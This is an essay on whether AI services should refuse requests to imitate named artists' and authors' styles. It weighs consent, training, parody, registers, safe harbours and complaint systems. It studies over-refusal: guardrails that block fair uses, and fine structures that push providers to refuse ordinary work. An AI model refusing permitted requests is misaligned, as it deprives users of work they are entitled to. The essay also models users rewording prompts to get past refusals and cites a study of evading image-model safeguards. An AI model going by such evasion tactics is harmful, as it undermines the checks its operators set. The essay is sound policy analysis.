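Artists have always imitated one another, so supporters of a duty to refuse have to explain why AI models shouldn't. According to The Next Web, Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, says nobody previously had the ability to imitate individual creators' styles "as well and as inexpensively as we now have with AI".

The costs in the fiction study support this. About $78 of the $81 median went to fine-tuning, which a publisher would do once per author. Each further 100,000 words cost $3. For the $25,000 that a human writer would charge for one manuscript, a publisher could generate enough raw text for more than 8,000. Few of these would be worth reading without a lot of editing, but no human imitator could write that many drafts.

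The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, replies that creative industries have panicked about new machines before. It cites the composer John Philip Sousa's 1906 prediction that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy music composition. Portrait painters feared the camera, but portraiture revived and photography led to new forms such as photojournalism.

EFF's history is a good reason not to predict the end of art, but it offers less reassurance to individual artists. Photography largely wiped out the trade in painted miniature portraits, even though painting survived. A camera also couldn't produce a portrait in a particular living painter's style on request.

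Scale can change what society should tolerate. Most people don't mind if a neighbour notices their car going past, but many would object to cameras that record every car in the country. The scale argument is therefore a good answer to the comparison with Didion, but it doesn't show that services should refuse the first request. A student who asks for one paragraph in Stephen King's style does no more harm than one who writes it by hand. If volume is the problem, a limit on how many imitations each customer can make would address it more directly.

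### Consent

Some creators object to being imitated without their consent, even when they lose nothing by it. Tim O'Brien, a board member of the Society of Illustrators, told CNN that artists deserve meaningful consent, fair compensation and accessible ways to challenge misuse of their work. The Hawaiian guitarist Makana is harsher about the use of dead musicians' voices. "You're taking a corpse from the ground and turning it into a slave," he says in Tang's *Intellectual Theft In The Artificial Age* (2026).

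Consent matters much more for using an artist's name than for imitating their style. Artists have never needed permission to borrow a style, and most of them would be worse off if they did. Putting a person's name on a product trades on their reputation and suggests that they approve. Hollie Mengert minded the use of her name more than anything else about the model of her style. A company can stop promoting artists' names without limiting what its model can generate.

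Creators also disagree about whether they want to be imitated. In 2023, the musician Grimes invited fans to make AI songs with her voice in return for half the royalties. Allowing all imitation would override Mengert's wishes, but a duty to refuse it all would override Grimes's unless creators could opt out of the protection.

The consent argument also concerns training. Developers copied books and pictures without asking, and many creators think they should at least not have to compete with the models' output.

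### Does training on the works create the duty?

Suppose a developer trains an image model on an illustrator's pictures without permission, and the model then refuses every request for her style. The developer still benefits from the copying, because her pictures helped the model learn to draw waves and light, and she still hasn't been paid. If the wrong was the unlicensed training, refusing to imitate her doesn't remedy it.

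Now suppose another developer trains a model only on licensed work, none of it the illustrator's. A user uploads three of her lighthouse pictures and asks for a fourth. The result could look just as much like her work, since *Opt-In Art* reports good imitations from a model trained only on photographs. If the wrong is the imitation, this developer has helped someone commit it without training on any of her pictures. A duty that applied only to models trained on her work would not cover this developer.

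Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the Columbia Law School copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer the best way to connect training with refusal. They suggest letting developers include copyrighted books in general training data, as long as guardrails stop the model from producing "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors. They would deny fair use protection to someone who fine-tunes a model on one author's books to imitate that author.

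This makes refusal an obligation that developers take on when they copy without permission. It also addresses Chhabria's point about how much of the threat depends on the copying. If the model refuses to imitate an author, the author is closer to where they would be if the developer had never copied their books.

The bargain depends on courts accepting that imitations can count against a developer even when they don't infringe. If the Department of Justice and EFF are right, developers can already legally train on the books and owe nothing in return. Under the bargain, developers could also pay for licences instead of refusing, which many authors might prefer. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that people can get around refusals by rephrasing their prompts, so a court would have to decide how effective a guardrail must be for the developer to qualify for protection.

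Sag takes a middle position. He treats training and output as separate acts but thinks a company's handling of outputs should affect how courts judge its training. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the copying that made them possible. But his example involves protected expression, so it has little bearing on a story that only imitates Rowling's style.

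Training a model on an artist's work gives the developer some responsibility for how the model uses the artist's name. Greg Rutkowski's name worked in prompts because the developer had trained the model on his captioned pictures. It seems reasonable to ask a company that copied his work without permission not to sell imitations under his name. But a general duty to refuse has to rest on the harm that imitation does rather than on how the model was trained, so it should apply to every model, including those trained entirely on licensed work.

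### Styles as shared material

The main objection to any such duty is that artists need to borrow from each other. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic against the music publishers, argues that copyright law leaves styles and tropes free so that others can build on them. EFF warns elsewhere that the dilution theory would give publishers "unchecked veto power" over work that might compete with theirs.

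Creative Commons points to *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, an American cartoon that many people take for Japanese anime. It might not exist if somebody had owned the anime style. The group also notes that readers can recognise the comic artist Jack Kirby's work at a glance and he influenced many later artists. A right to stop people from evoking him would have affected much of the comics industry.

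Courts have come close to restricting style in music. Marvin Gaye's family won a case over the song "Blurred Lines", and an appeals court upheld the verdict. A dissenting judge said the decision let the family do what nobody had done before, "copyright a musical style", but the majority called that hyperbole. Songwriters could reasonably worry about what they may imitate, since the judges disagreed about it.

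Supporters' best reply is probably that a duty on AI services, unlike a new form of copyright, wouldn't give anyone ownership of a style. A cartoonist could still study Kirby and draw like him by hand, so the duty would restrict much less than the veto EFF fears.

A duty to refuse would still limit what artists can do with AI. EFF cites Nettrice Gaskins, whose AI portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler was displayed at San Francisco's airport, and Alex Smith, who uses AI to create Black superheroes. It also notes that people who can't hold a brush can dictate prompts. Most of this work doesn't depend on naming a living artist, and a service that refused prompts naming one could still draw almost anything else. But a disabled artist who wants to experiment with someone's style may be unable to do so by hand.

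A law aimed at machines could also be extended to people. Authors Alliance warned in its brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If lawmakers accept that a style belongs to someone when software imitates it, lawyers will soon ask why a human competitor should be treated differently. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by stating that the duty creates no rights against people who work by hand.

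### Parody, teaching and criticism

Some uses require close imitation. For years, a bar in Los Angeles ran a contest for the best bad Hemingway, and the entries only worked if readers recognised him. A teacher may want the same scene in two authors' styles for a class to compare. A critic who thinks a novelist has become predictable could test this by generating a page in the novelist's style and seeing whether readers can distinguish it from the novelist's own writing.

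EFF, citing the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, says some of the guardrails that companies adopt to avoid lawsuits may block fair uses and mislead the public about what the law allows. ChatGPT's refusal to imitate Agatha Christie on copyright grounds is an example.

Supporters can reply that a duty could exempt parody, as Chakrabarty and colleagues propose. The service would then have to recognise parody. If adding "as a parody" to the prompt is enough, anyone can add it to avoid a refusal. If the service has to judge whether the result is funny or critical enough, it will turn away many legitimate users, including those whose parodies aren't funny.

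An exemption for teaching has the same problem, since anyone can claim to be a teacher. A service could check for a school account, but that would exclude people who learn on their own, as Didion did.

These losses are small for each user, because people can still write their own parodies and teachers can use passages from the real books. Whether the losses outweigh the benefit to creators depends on how well refusals work.

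### Who would gain from refusals?

Users can often get much of a creator's style by describing it instead of naming the creator, so refusals mainly stop people who don't bother to rephrase. People who sell imitations have a good reason to try again, so refusals are more likely to deter students and fans, who pose less of a threat to the creator's income.

A duty to refuse could harm users more than it helps creators. After ChatGPT began refusing authors' names in prompts in July 2026, one Reddit user complained that their very specific prompts had produced exactly what they wanted, The Next Web reports. The change inconvenienced that user, whether or not it helped any author.

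Supporters can fairly answer that inconvenience often deters people. Shops lock up expensive goods even though a determined thief can break the lock. If nine in ten users gave up after a refusal, the number of imitations would fall sharply, even if the rest still got what they wanted. OpenAI could test this by counting from its own records how many people who asked for a named author's style in late July then got a similar story without naming the author. Without such figures, neither side can say how much the refusals achieve.

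Refusals would also tend to help famous creators more than little-known ones, and the benefits could go to rights owners, who are often not the artists. Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of the pictures that Mengert's imitator used. If the duty were owed to rights owners, a studio could demand a refusal and then sell an exception, and the artist might get nothing.

EFF and the Department of Justice similarly argue that only the largest AI companies could afford to license all their training data. The department adds that the fees would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". This argument has less force against a duty to refuse, because refusing certain requests is much cheaper than licensing millions of books. But a small developer would still have to build and maintain the safeguards, and a vague duty would favour companies with large legal departments.

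Lawmakers could avoid these outcomes by giving the right to the individual creator and making registration free. But the register would then hold many more names, artists who paint alike would have more disputes, and models would refuse more user requests.

### Payment, labels and takedowns

The Authors Guild has mainly demanded payment. In a 2023 open letter, it asked AI companies to get permission for training, to pay for past and future use of authors' books, and to pay for using the books in AI output, "whether or not the outputs are infringing under current law". An author who received a fair fee for imitations might not want the service to refuse to produce them.

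Industry groups say licensing is practical. In separate 2026 briefs, the Copyright Alliance described licensing markets for AI training as robust, and RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* said a workable market already exists for music. Sag disagrees about general training data. He says deals can work for large, concentrated collections such as Reddit's, but not for the trillions of words a leading model needs.

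Licensing named styles is a much smaller task than licensing everything a model learns from. A service would need agreements only with the creators whose names it lets people use, and it could refuse requests for any others by default, as Suno can under its Warner deal. It could also count the requests for each name and pay creators accordingly.

The payments might disappoint most artists. At one cent per picture, the 93,000 early Stable Diffusion prompts that named Greg Rutkowski would have earned him $930, and the roughly 2,000 that named Picasso would have earned his heirs $20. The count covered only some of the traffic, and a service could charge more. But if it charged much more, users would describe the style instead of naming the artist, and pay nothing.

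If AI text were labeled, people could still imitate creators, but buyers would know what they were getting. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts could make fair use depend on prominent disclosure that a machine wrote the text, at least where the imitations are weaker. They expect that some readers would then choose the human author. Their study didn't test this, because none of the readers knew which excerpts were AI-generated. Even readers who know might choose the AI text if it is cheap enough.

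Labels also rely on the seller's honesty. The person selling fake Burnham watercolours did not intend to label them, and a detector that catches 3% of fine-tuned text won't expose many unlabelled novels. A label could even make things worse for an artist like Mengert if it said "AI-generated in the style of" and then gave her name, because it would advertise the imitation as well as inform the public.

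Takedowns come closest to what O'Brien wants, since they give artists a way to challenge misuse. Burnham could send the platforms a link to a fake profile, and a person could review the evidence and remove the profile. Nobody would have to guess in advance which prompts are harmful, and takedowns would not affect students and parodists who keep their work private.

The drawback is that the artist has to find and report each imitation, and a seller can open a new account in minutes. American copyright law already has a takedown system, but it covers infringing copies, not styles. Extending it to every resemblance would invite complaints against honest artists who happen to work in a similar style. A complaint would be much easier to judge if the seller had used the artist's name or pretended to be them.

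## Forms a duty could take and what each would catch

A government that wanted to restrict imitation would still have to decide what to require of AI services. It could tell them to refuse every request that names a creator, or only requests that name someone on a public register. It could ask for reasonable measures and let each company choose its own, or forbid recognisable imitations however the user asked for them. Or it could require services to act only after a creator complains.

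| Duty | What the provider must do | How an inspector would test it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse named requests | Detect creators' names in prompts and decline | Send prompts with names and count refusals | Users, through mistaken refusals |
| Refuse for registered creators | Check prompts against a public list | Send registered names and aliases | The register's operator, and creators who sign up |
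| Take reasonable measures | Choose safeguards, document them and keep them current | Review records and run test prompts | Providers, especially small ones |
| Prevent recognisable imitation | Keep it out of the output, whatever the prompt | Look for any recognisable result | Providers, and users who lose permitted work |
| Act on complaint | Investigate reports and stop repeats | Check past decisions and response times | Creators, who have to find the imitations |

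### Refusing named requests

A rule requiring services to refuse requests that name a creator is easy to write and test. An inspector could ask a service to imitate 500 named creators and count the refusals. High refusal rates are clearly achievable, since the three strictest image services in Sony's March 2026 tests refused about 80% of requests that named a creator.

How much imitation this would stop depends on how many people use the name in the first place. Let s be the share of imitation requests that name the creator, n the refusal rate for named requests and d the refusal rate for descriptive ones. Then:

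blocked share = s × n + (1 − s) × d

With n = 80% and d = 7.5% (the midpoint of the 7–8% average for descriptions in the same tests), the service blocks about 73% of requests if 90% of them name the creator (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.7275). If only half name the creator, it blocks about 44% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.4375).

Nobody knows the real value of s. About a quarter of the Midjourney prompts that Su and colleagues sampled named an artist, but the sample included many prompts from people who weren't trying to imitate anyone. The value would probably also fall once users learned that names no longer worked.

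Some users will try again after a refusal. Suppose a share r of them drop the name and submit one description instead. The service refuses 7.5% of those descriptions too, so the final blocked share is:

s × n × [1 − r × (1 − d)] + (1 − s) × d

| Refused users who reword (r) | Blocked if s = 90% | Blocked if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 50% | 39% | 25% |
| All | 6% | 7% |

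The rule works fairly well if most people give up after a refusal, but hardly at all if most reword the request. The best evidence on how people respond comes from ordinary chatbot conversations. A chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one the next time, so Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, could compare what users did afterwards. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no clear effect, and Kireyev attributes one of those results to persistent users who retried the refused request.

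Refusals therefore drive some people away, but Kireyev studied toxic and otherwise risky prompts and counted any further message, not just reworded requests. A company could adapt the method to its own logs to measure r for imitation. Labelling the refusals cost Kireyev only about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

Rewording can also fail, particularly when a service does more than check for names. In *Moderator* (2024), researchers offered people a bonus for getting forbidden pictures out of an image model with added safeguards, and 65% of participants couldn't do it within 15 attempts.

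The calculation combines figures from two groups of services. The 80% comes from the three strictest, while the 7.5% is an average for all 14 models, including three that refused nothing. According to Hoag and colleagues, the strictest three refused named requests two to five times as often as descriptions, so their own d would be between 16% and 40%. With s at 90% and half of refused users rewording, the blocked share would be 43–54% instead of 39%.

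All these rates also come from characters, celebrities and logos, so they only illustrate what might happen with style. A service would probably catch fewer descriptions of an illustrator's line and palette than of Wonder Woman's costume. But a style description that gets through may not produce a very close imitation.

A name rule would wrongly block many prompts that imitate nobody in particular. In Su and colleagues' sample, 14.7% of prompts named one artist and 10.8% named several, so about four in ten of the prompts with names mixed artists. Each extra name has less effect on the picture, and the result may not look like the work of any of them. Unless the rule also specifies whether it covers long-dead creators such as Rembrandt and Dickens, companies would have to guess.

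### Keeping a register

With a register, the company refuses requests to imitate the people on the list and nobody else, so it doesn't have to guess whom the duty covers. Nobody could register Dickens, so a teacher could still ask for a passage in his style. The duty wouldn't catch imitations of creators who haven't registered, or most requests that describe a registered creator without naming them.

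DeviantArt's blocking form was a small version of this. It let artists list their aliases and named creations as well as their names, as *Creatives Fight Back* explains. *Stylebreeder* (2024), which offers a large collection of AI-generated styles, also has an opt-out form. It found the Russian illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov named in 208,000 prompts and the Japanese game artist Akihiko Yoshida in 81,000. The operator of a register could use counts like these to contact the most imitated artists, many of whom would otherwise never hear of the register.

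The EU has studied a much larger register for a different purpose. Its copyright law lets rightsholders opt their works out of AI training, but developers struggle to find the opt-outs. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that a European Commission study published in July 2026 found an EU-wide register feasible and proposed first testing a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies.

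Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes a registry in which the rightsholder's software would compute a fingerprint from a file's contents, create a record and attach the opt-out. A developer would later compute the fingerprint of each file it collects and check it against the registry. The fingerprint survives compression, cropping and small edits, so it can identify a copy that has lost its caption and its creator's name.

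Fingerprinting, like other tools that match copies, can't recognise a style, so a register meant to prevent imitation would have to list people instead of works, with their aliases and perhaps a few samples. Signing up would at least be quicker for an illustrator than fingerprinting thousands of pictures.

Even so, somebody has to pay for it. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* warns that the training registry would be expensive to build and maintain, and that AI companies might still not obey it. STM represents academic publishers, who generally have more staff for this work than an illustrator does. Britain shelved its plan for training opt-outs after consultation respondents said it would burden individual creators too much, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

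*From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) proposes a network of certified registries instead of a single one. The proposal draws on 18 months of running CommonsDB, a public registry of works that are free to use. To cover imitation, illustrators' and writers' associations could each run a list, and services could check them all through one search tool. Creators who belong to no association would need a free public list.

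### Who could register

It is harder for people to prove that a style is theirs than that a face is. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that people who enrol in YouTube's tool for finding videos that use their likeness must submit a government ID and a video selfie. These can show an applicant's name and appearance, but they can't show that he drew the pictures he says are his.

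The operator would need other evidence, such as a publishing contract or control of the artist's website. The EU study's registry would avoid this problem because it would not "adjudicate ownership", but a register of creators would have to settle competing claims to a name. Writers who use pen names, such as the Italian novelist Elena Ferrante, would have to reveal themselves to the operator or register through a publisher.

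Creators can also share a name. John Martin was a nineteenth-century English artist who painted scenes of catastrophe, and a living illustrator with the same name should not be able to stop people from imitating the painter. A language model could probably tell which one the user means if the prompt mentions collapsing cities, and could otherwise ask.

Lawmakers would have to decide how long an entry lasts after the creator dies. If they copied the usual copyright term in Europe, life plus 70 years, Picasso's heirs could keep him on the register until the end of 2043. A term of perhaps ten years would have helped Kim Jung Gi's family, who faced an imitation model within a day of his death, while leaving most twentieth-century art open to imitation. Heirs may disagree, so creators should be able to record their wishes when they register.

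A short term would also keep nearly all out-of-copyright work available. Studios are the main exception, because they can long outlive their early copyrights. Disney's *Steamboat Willie* has been free to copy in the United States since 2024, and it would be odd if Disney could register its name and block new cartoons in that style. Limiting the register to individuals would avoid this, although it would leave out artists who draw together under a studio's name.

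Parody and study need an exception that doesn't depend on what users say about themselves. A rule could let each account make a few imitations of a registered creator every month. That would cover most parodists and students without requiring software to judge whether a request is parody. Someone who wanted hundreds of pictures to sell would have to open many accounts, which services already try to detect.

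### Reasonable measures and safe harbours

A duty to take reasonable measures would let a company combine methods and replace them as better ones appear. The EU code and the Chinese order about Ultraman take roughly this approach to infringing copies. In its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, supports "targeted and proportionate responses to demonstrated output-side harms" over broad mandatory licensing. That wording could cover a duty like this, but supporters would first have to show that imitating style does enough harm.

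The definition of "reasonable" would determine which imitations the service lets through and which legitimate requests it blocks, so the duty needs an audit. A regulator could keep a secret set of test prompts that name creators, misspell their names or describe their work. The set should also include requests the service ought to accept, such as an imitation of Dickens, a small-town horror story or a question about an artist's life. Otherwise, a service could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

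Testing from outside has limits. In the Sony tests, error messages showed only that content moderation had acted, so Hoag and colleagues couldn't tell whether a blocklist, a prompt classifier or an image filter was responsible. A regulator could require companies to log which safeguard acted. The regulator could also score written outputs with Scharrenberg and Sun's PSALM, once lawyers have checked its accuracy. An annual audit would quickly go out of date because a company can change a model's behaviour within days.

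A safe harbour would protect a company from liability if it met certain conditions, so companies would know when they had done enough. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, for example, a video site isn't liable for its users' infringing uploads if it removes them when notified and meets several other requirements.

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, explain why that law fits generative AI poorly. Several companies may share responsibility for one output, and the provider helps make the content instead of just storing it. Takedown notices work for a file that stays in one place, but a model delivers new content straight to the user, where the rightsholder may never see it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that India's safe harbour is unlikely to cover a company whose model composes the statement at issue.

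Lin and Guan propose an "AI harbour" with different conditions for each company in the chain. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate the data, reduce memorisation and watermark outputs. The companies that offer the model to users would run filters, handle complaints and deal with repeat infringers. A new division of the Copyright Office would certify and audit companies.

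The proposal concerns infringing outputs, and extending it to style isn't straightforward. Protection from liability is only valuable to a company that might otherwise be liable, and imitating a style is mostly lawful. Lawmakers would have to either create a duty about style first or make style safeguards a condition of protection against ordinary copyright claims. The second option could work quite well, because AI companies badly want that protection. But it would also let publishers and studios use copyright law to restrict something copyright doesn't cover, and critics of a duty would reasonably object to that.

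Small developers could struggle to pay for certification audits that large ones could easily afford. Once certified, a company also has less reason to improve its filter before the next inspection.

### Preventing recognisable imitation whatever the prompt

An outcome duty would, in theory, catch the most cases. The provider would break the law whenever its model produced a recognisable imitation, whether the user typed a name, described a style, uploaded paintings or wasn't trying to imitate anybody.

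To test compliance, someone would have to decide what counts as recognisable. If the definition relied on an informed audience, a regulator could show pictures to people who know the illustrator's work and ask whose style they see. The set should include pictures by similar artists, because otherwise the panel might name the illustrator every time. This would be slow but feasible for a few hundred pictures. A service that makes millions a day would have to use software, which often misidentifies style, especially when artists paint alike.

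The penalties could make those mistakes worse. Suppose a company pays a fine F for each imitation it lets through and loses L in business for each innocent picture it blocks. If p is the probability that a picture is an imitation, blocking is cheaper when:

p × F > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (F + L)

If a company is fined $1,000 for each imitation it lets through and loses $1 for each legitimate picture it refuses, it should block any picture with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being an imitation. It would refuse a lot of ordinary fantasy art to avoid one imitation of Greg Rutkowski. Fines for wrong refusals would encourage it to block less, but few users would bother to report a refusal.

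An outcome duty makes more sense for voices and faces, which software recognises much better. The EU may take up that narrower problem first. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, which closed in November 2026, had a section on AI-generated imitations of performers. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), prepared for the consultation, argues that personality rights suit deepfakes better than copyright does, because they protect a person's autonomy.

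### Acting on complaints

Under a complaint duty, a service could accept every request until someone complained. It would then investigate and, if the complaint was justified, remove a published picture, block a name or take down a fine-tuned model. This duty would wrongly block less than the other forms, but it would miss private imitations that take work away from a creator, such as a magazine's in-house illustrations, unless the creator recognised them in print.

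YouTube's Content ID is one such system. It compares uploaded videos with reference files from rightsholders, who can then claim a match. It processed a record 2.5 billion claims in 2025 (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

Uploaders rarely dispute Content ID claims, but they usually win when they do. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives a dispute rate of 0.54% for automated claims and 1.13% for manual ones, or about 12 million disputes in total. Uploaders won more than 65% of these, nearly 8 million, mostly because the claimant dropped the claim or didn't reply in time.

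The low dispute rate doesn't prove that the other claims were right, since many people won't bother to dispute a claim on a holiday video. It does show the value of a deadline after which the claimant's silence counts in the user's favour. A system for style would need such a deadline even more, because recognising a style is much harder than finding copies of particular recordings and videos, which is what Content ID does.

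YouTube also has to choose between openness and reliability. According to YouTube, in 2022 anyone could use its complaint form, more than 2.5 million channels could use a tool that found reposts, and only about 9,000 partners had Content ID. The partners had to show that they needed it and had the staff to run it. Google's *Transparency Report* for late 2023 says the rate of attempted abuse was ten times as high in the open form as in the restricted tools. A little-known illustrator would probably have only the open form, so a complaint duty would need to deal with false claims without shutting her out. Checking identities and suspending people who repeatedly lie would help.

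YouTube's likeness tool may be the better template, because it protects a person instead of a particular work. It searches uploads for the faces of enrolled people, who can review the matches and request removal. Staff then consider factors such as parody and satire, and YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that "detection does not guarantee removal". Staff can judge parody far more easily from a finished video than they could from a prompt.

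A marketplace could do something similar for style by sending an illustrator the listings that look most like her work and letting her ignore the bad matches. Someone neutral should still make the final decision on removal. DeviantArt said it would ask the artist in unclear cases. The artist knows the work best, but also has the most to gain from a removal.

### Developers, services and users

A rule must also specify who bears the duty. In the OpenAI and Suno cases, the Munich court held the companies responsible rather than their users. The argument for holding the company responsible is strongest when the user did nothing to bring about the result.

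*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* tries to make the point precise by asking whether a user would have been likely to copy a work in a "clean room", where the model had never learned from it. The plumbing firm that wanted a retro poster would not have got Mario from such a model, so the firm is blameless. Someone who uploads an illustrator's picture of a lighthouse and asks for a near-identical one could get it even from a model that had never seen her work, so that user is mostly responsible for the result. The paper deals with copyright infringement, but the same question is also useful for judging imitation of style.

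*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that most providers now promise in their contracts to cover certain customers' legal costs over a model's outputs. A new duty would give providers and customers another risk to negotiate, and providers would probably raise their prices to cover the cost.

Open-weight developers are the hardest case. If a law held them responsible whenever their model produced a recognisable imitation, a developer could erase thousands of styles before release and still break the law when a stranger spent $2 fine-tuning the model on 32 pictures. The developer couldn't prevent the fine-tuning, recall downloaded copies or install a filter on users' computers. The only safe way to comply would be to keep the weights private, so the duty would be close to a ban on releasing open weights.

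Lawmakers could apply the duty only to the model as the developer released it. That would be fairer, but a strict standard would still be nearly impossible to meet, because descriptions can bring back styles that erasure was supposed to remove. A duty to take reasonable measures would be more flexible and could, for instance, require developers not to advertise artists' names or to test how strongly the most common names affect the output.

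A duty that applies only to hosted services avoids the problem but does not cover local use, because no company receives the prompt or sees the picture. People who sell imitations in bulk would have the strongest reason to switch to a local model.

A duty would be more practical to apply to sites that share fine-tuned models. Their files are public, stay in one place and often carry the artist's name, so ordinary complaints work much better against them than against a chatbot's private answers. Removing a file doesn't delete the copies people already have, but it makes the model harder for others to find.

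A duty on users would in theory cover people who run models locally. It would be fairest when applied to people who sell imitations under a creator's name, since they know what they are doing and a marketplace can often identify them. Enforcing it against private use would require monitoring what people do on their own computers.
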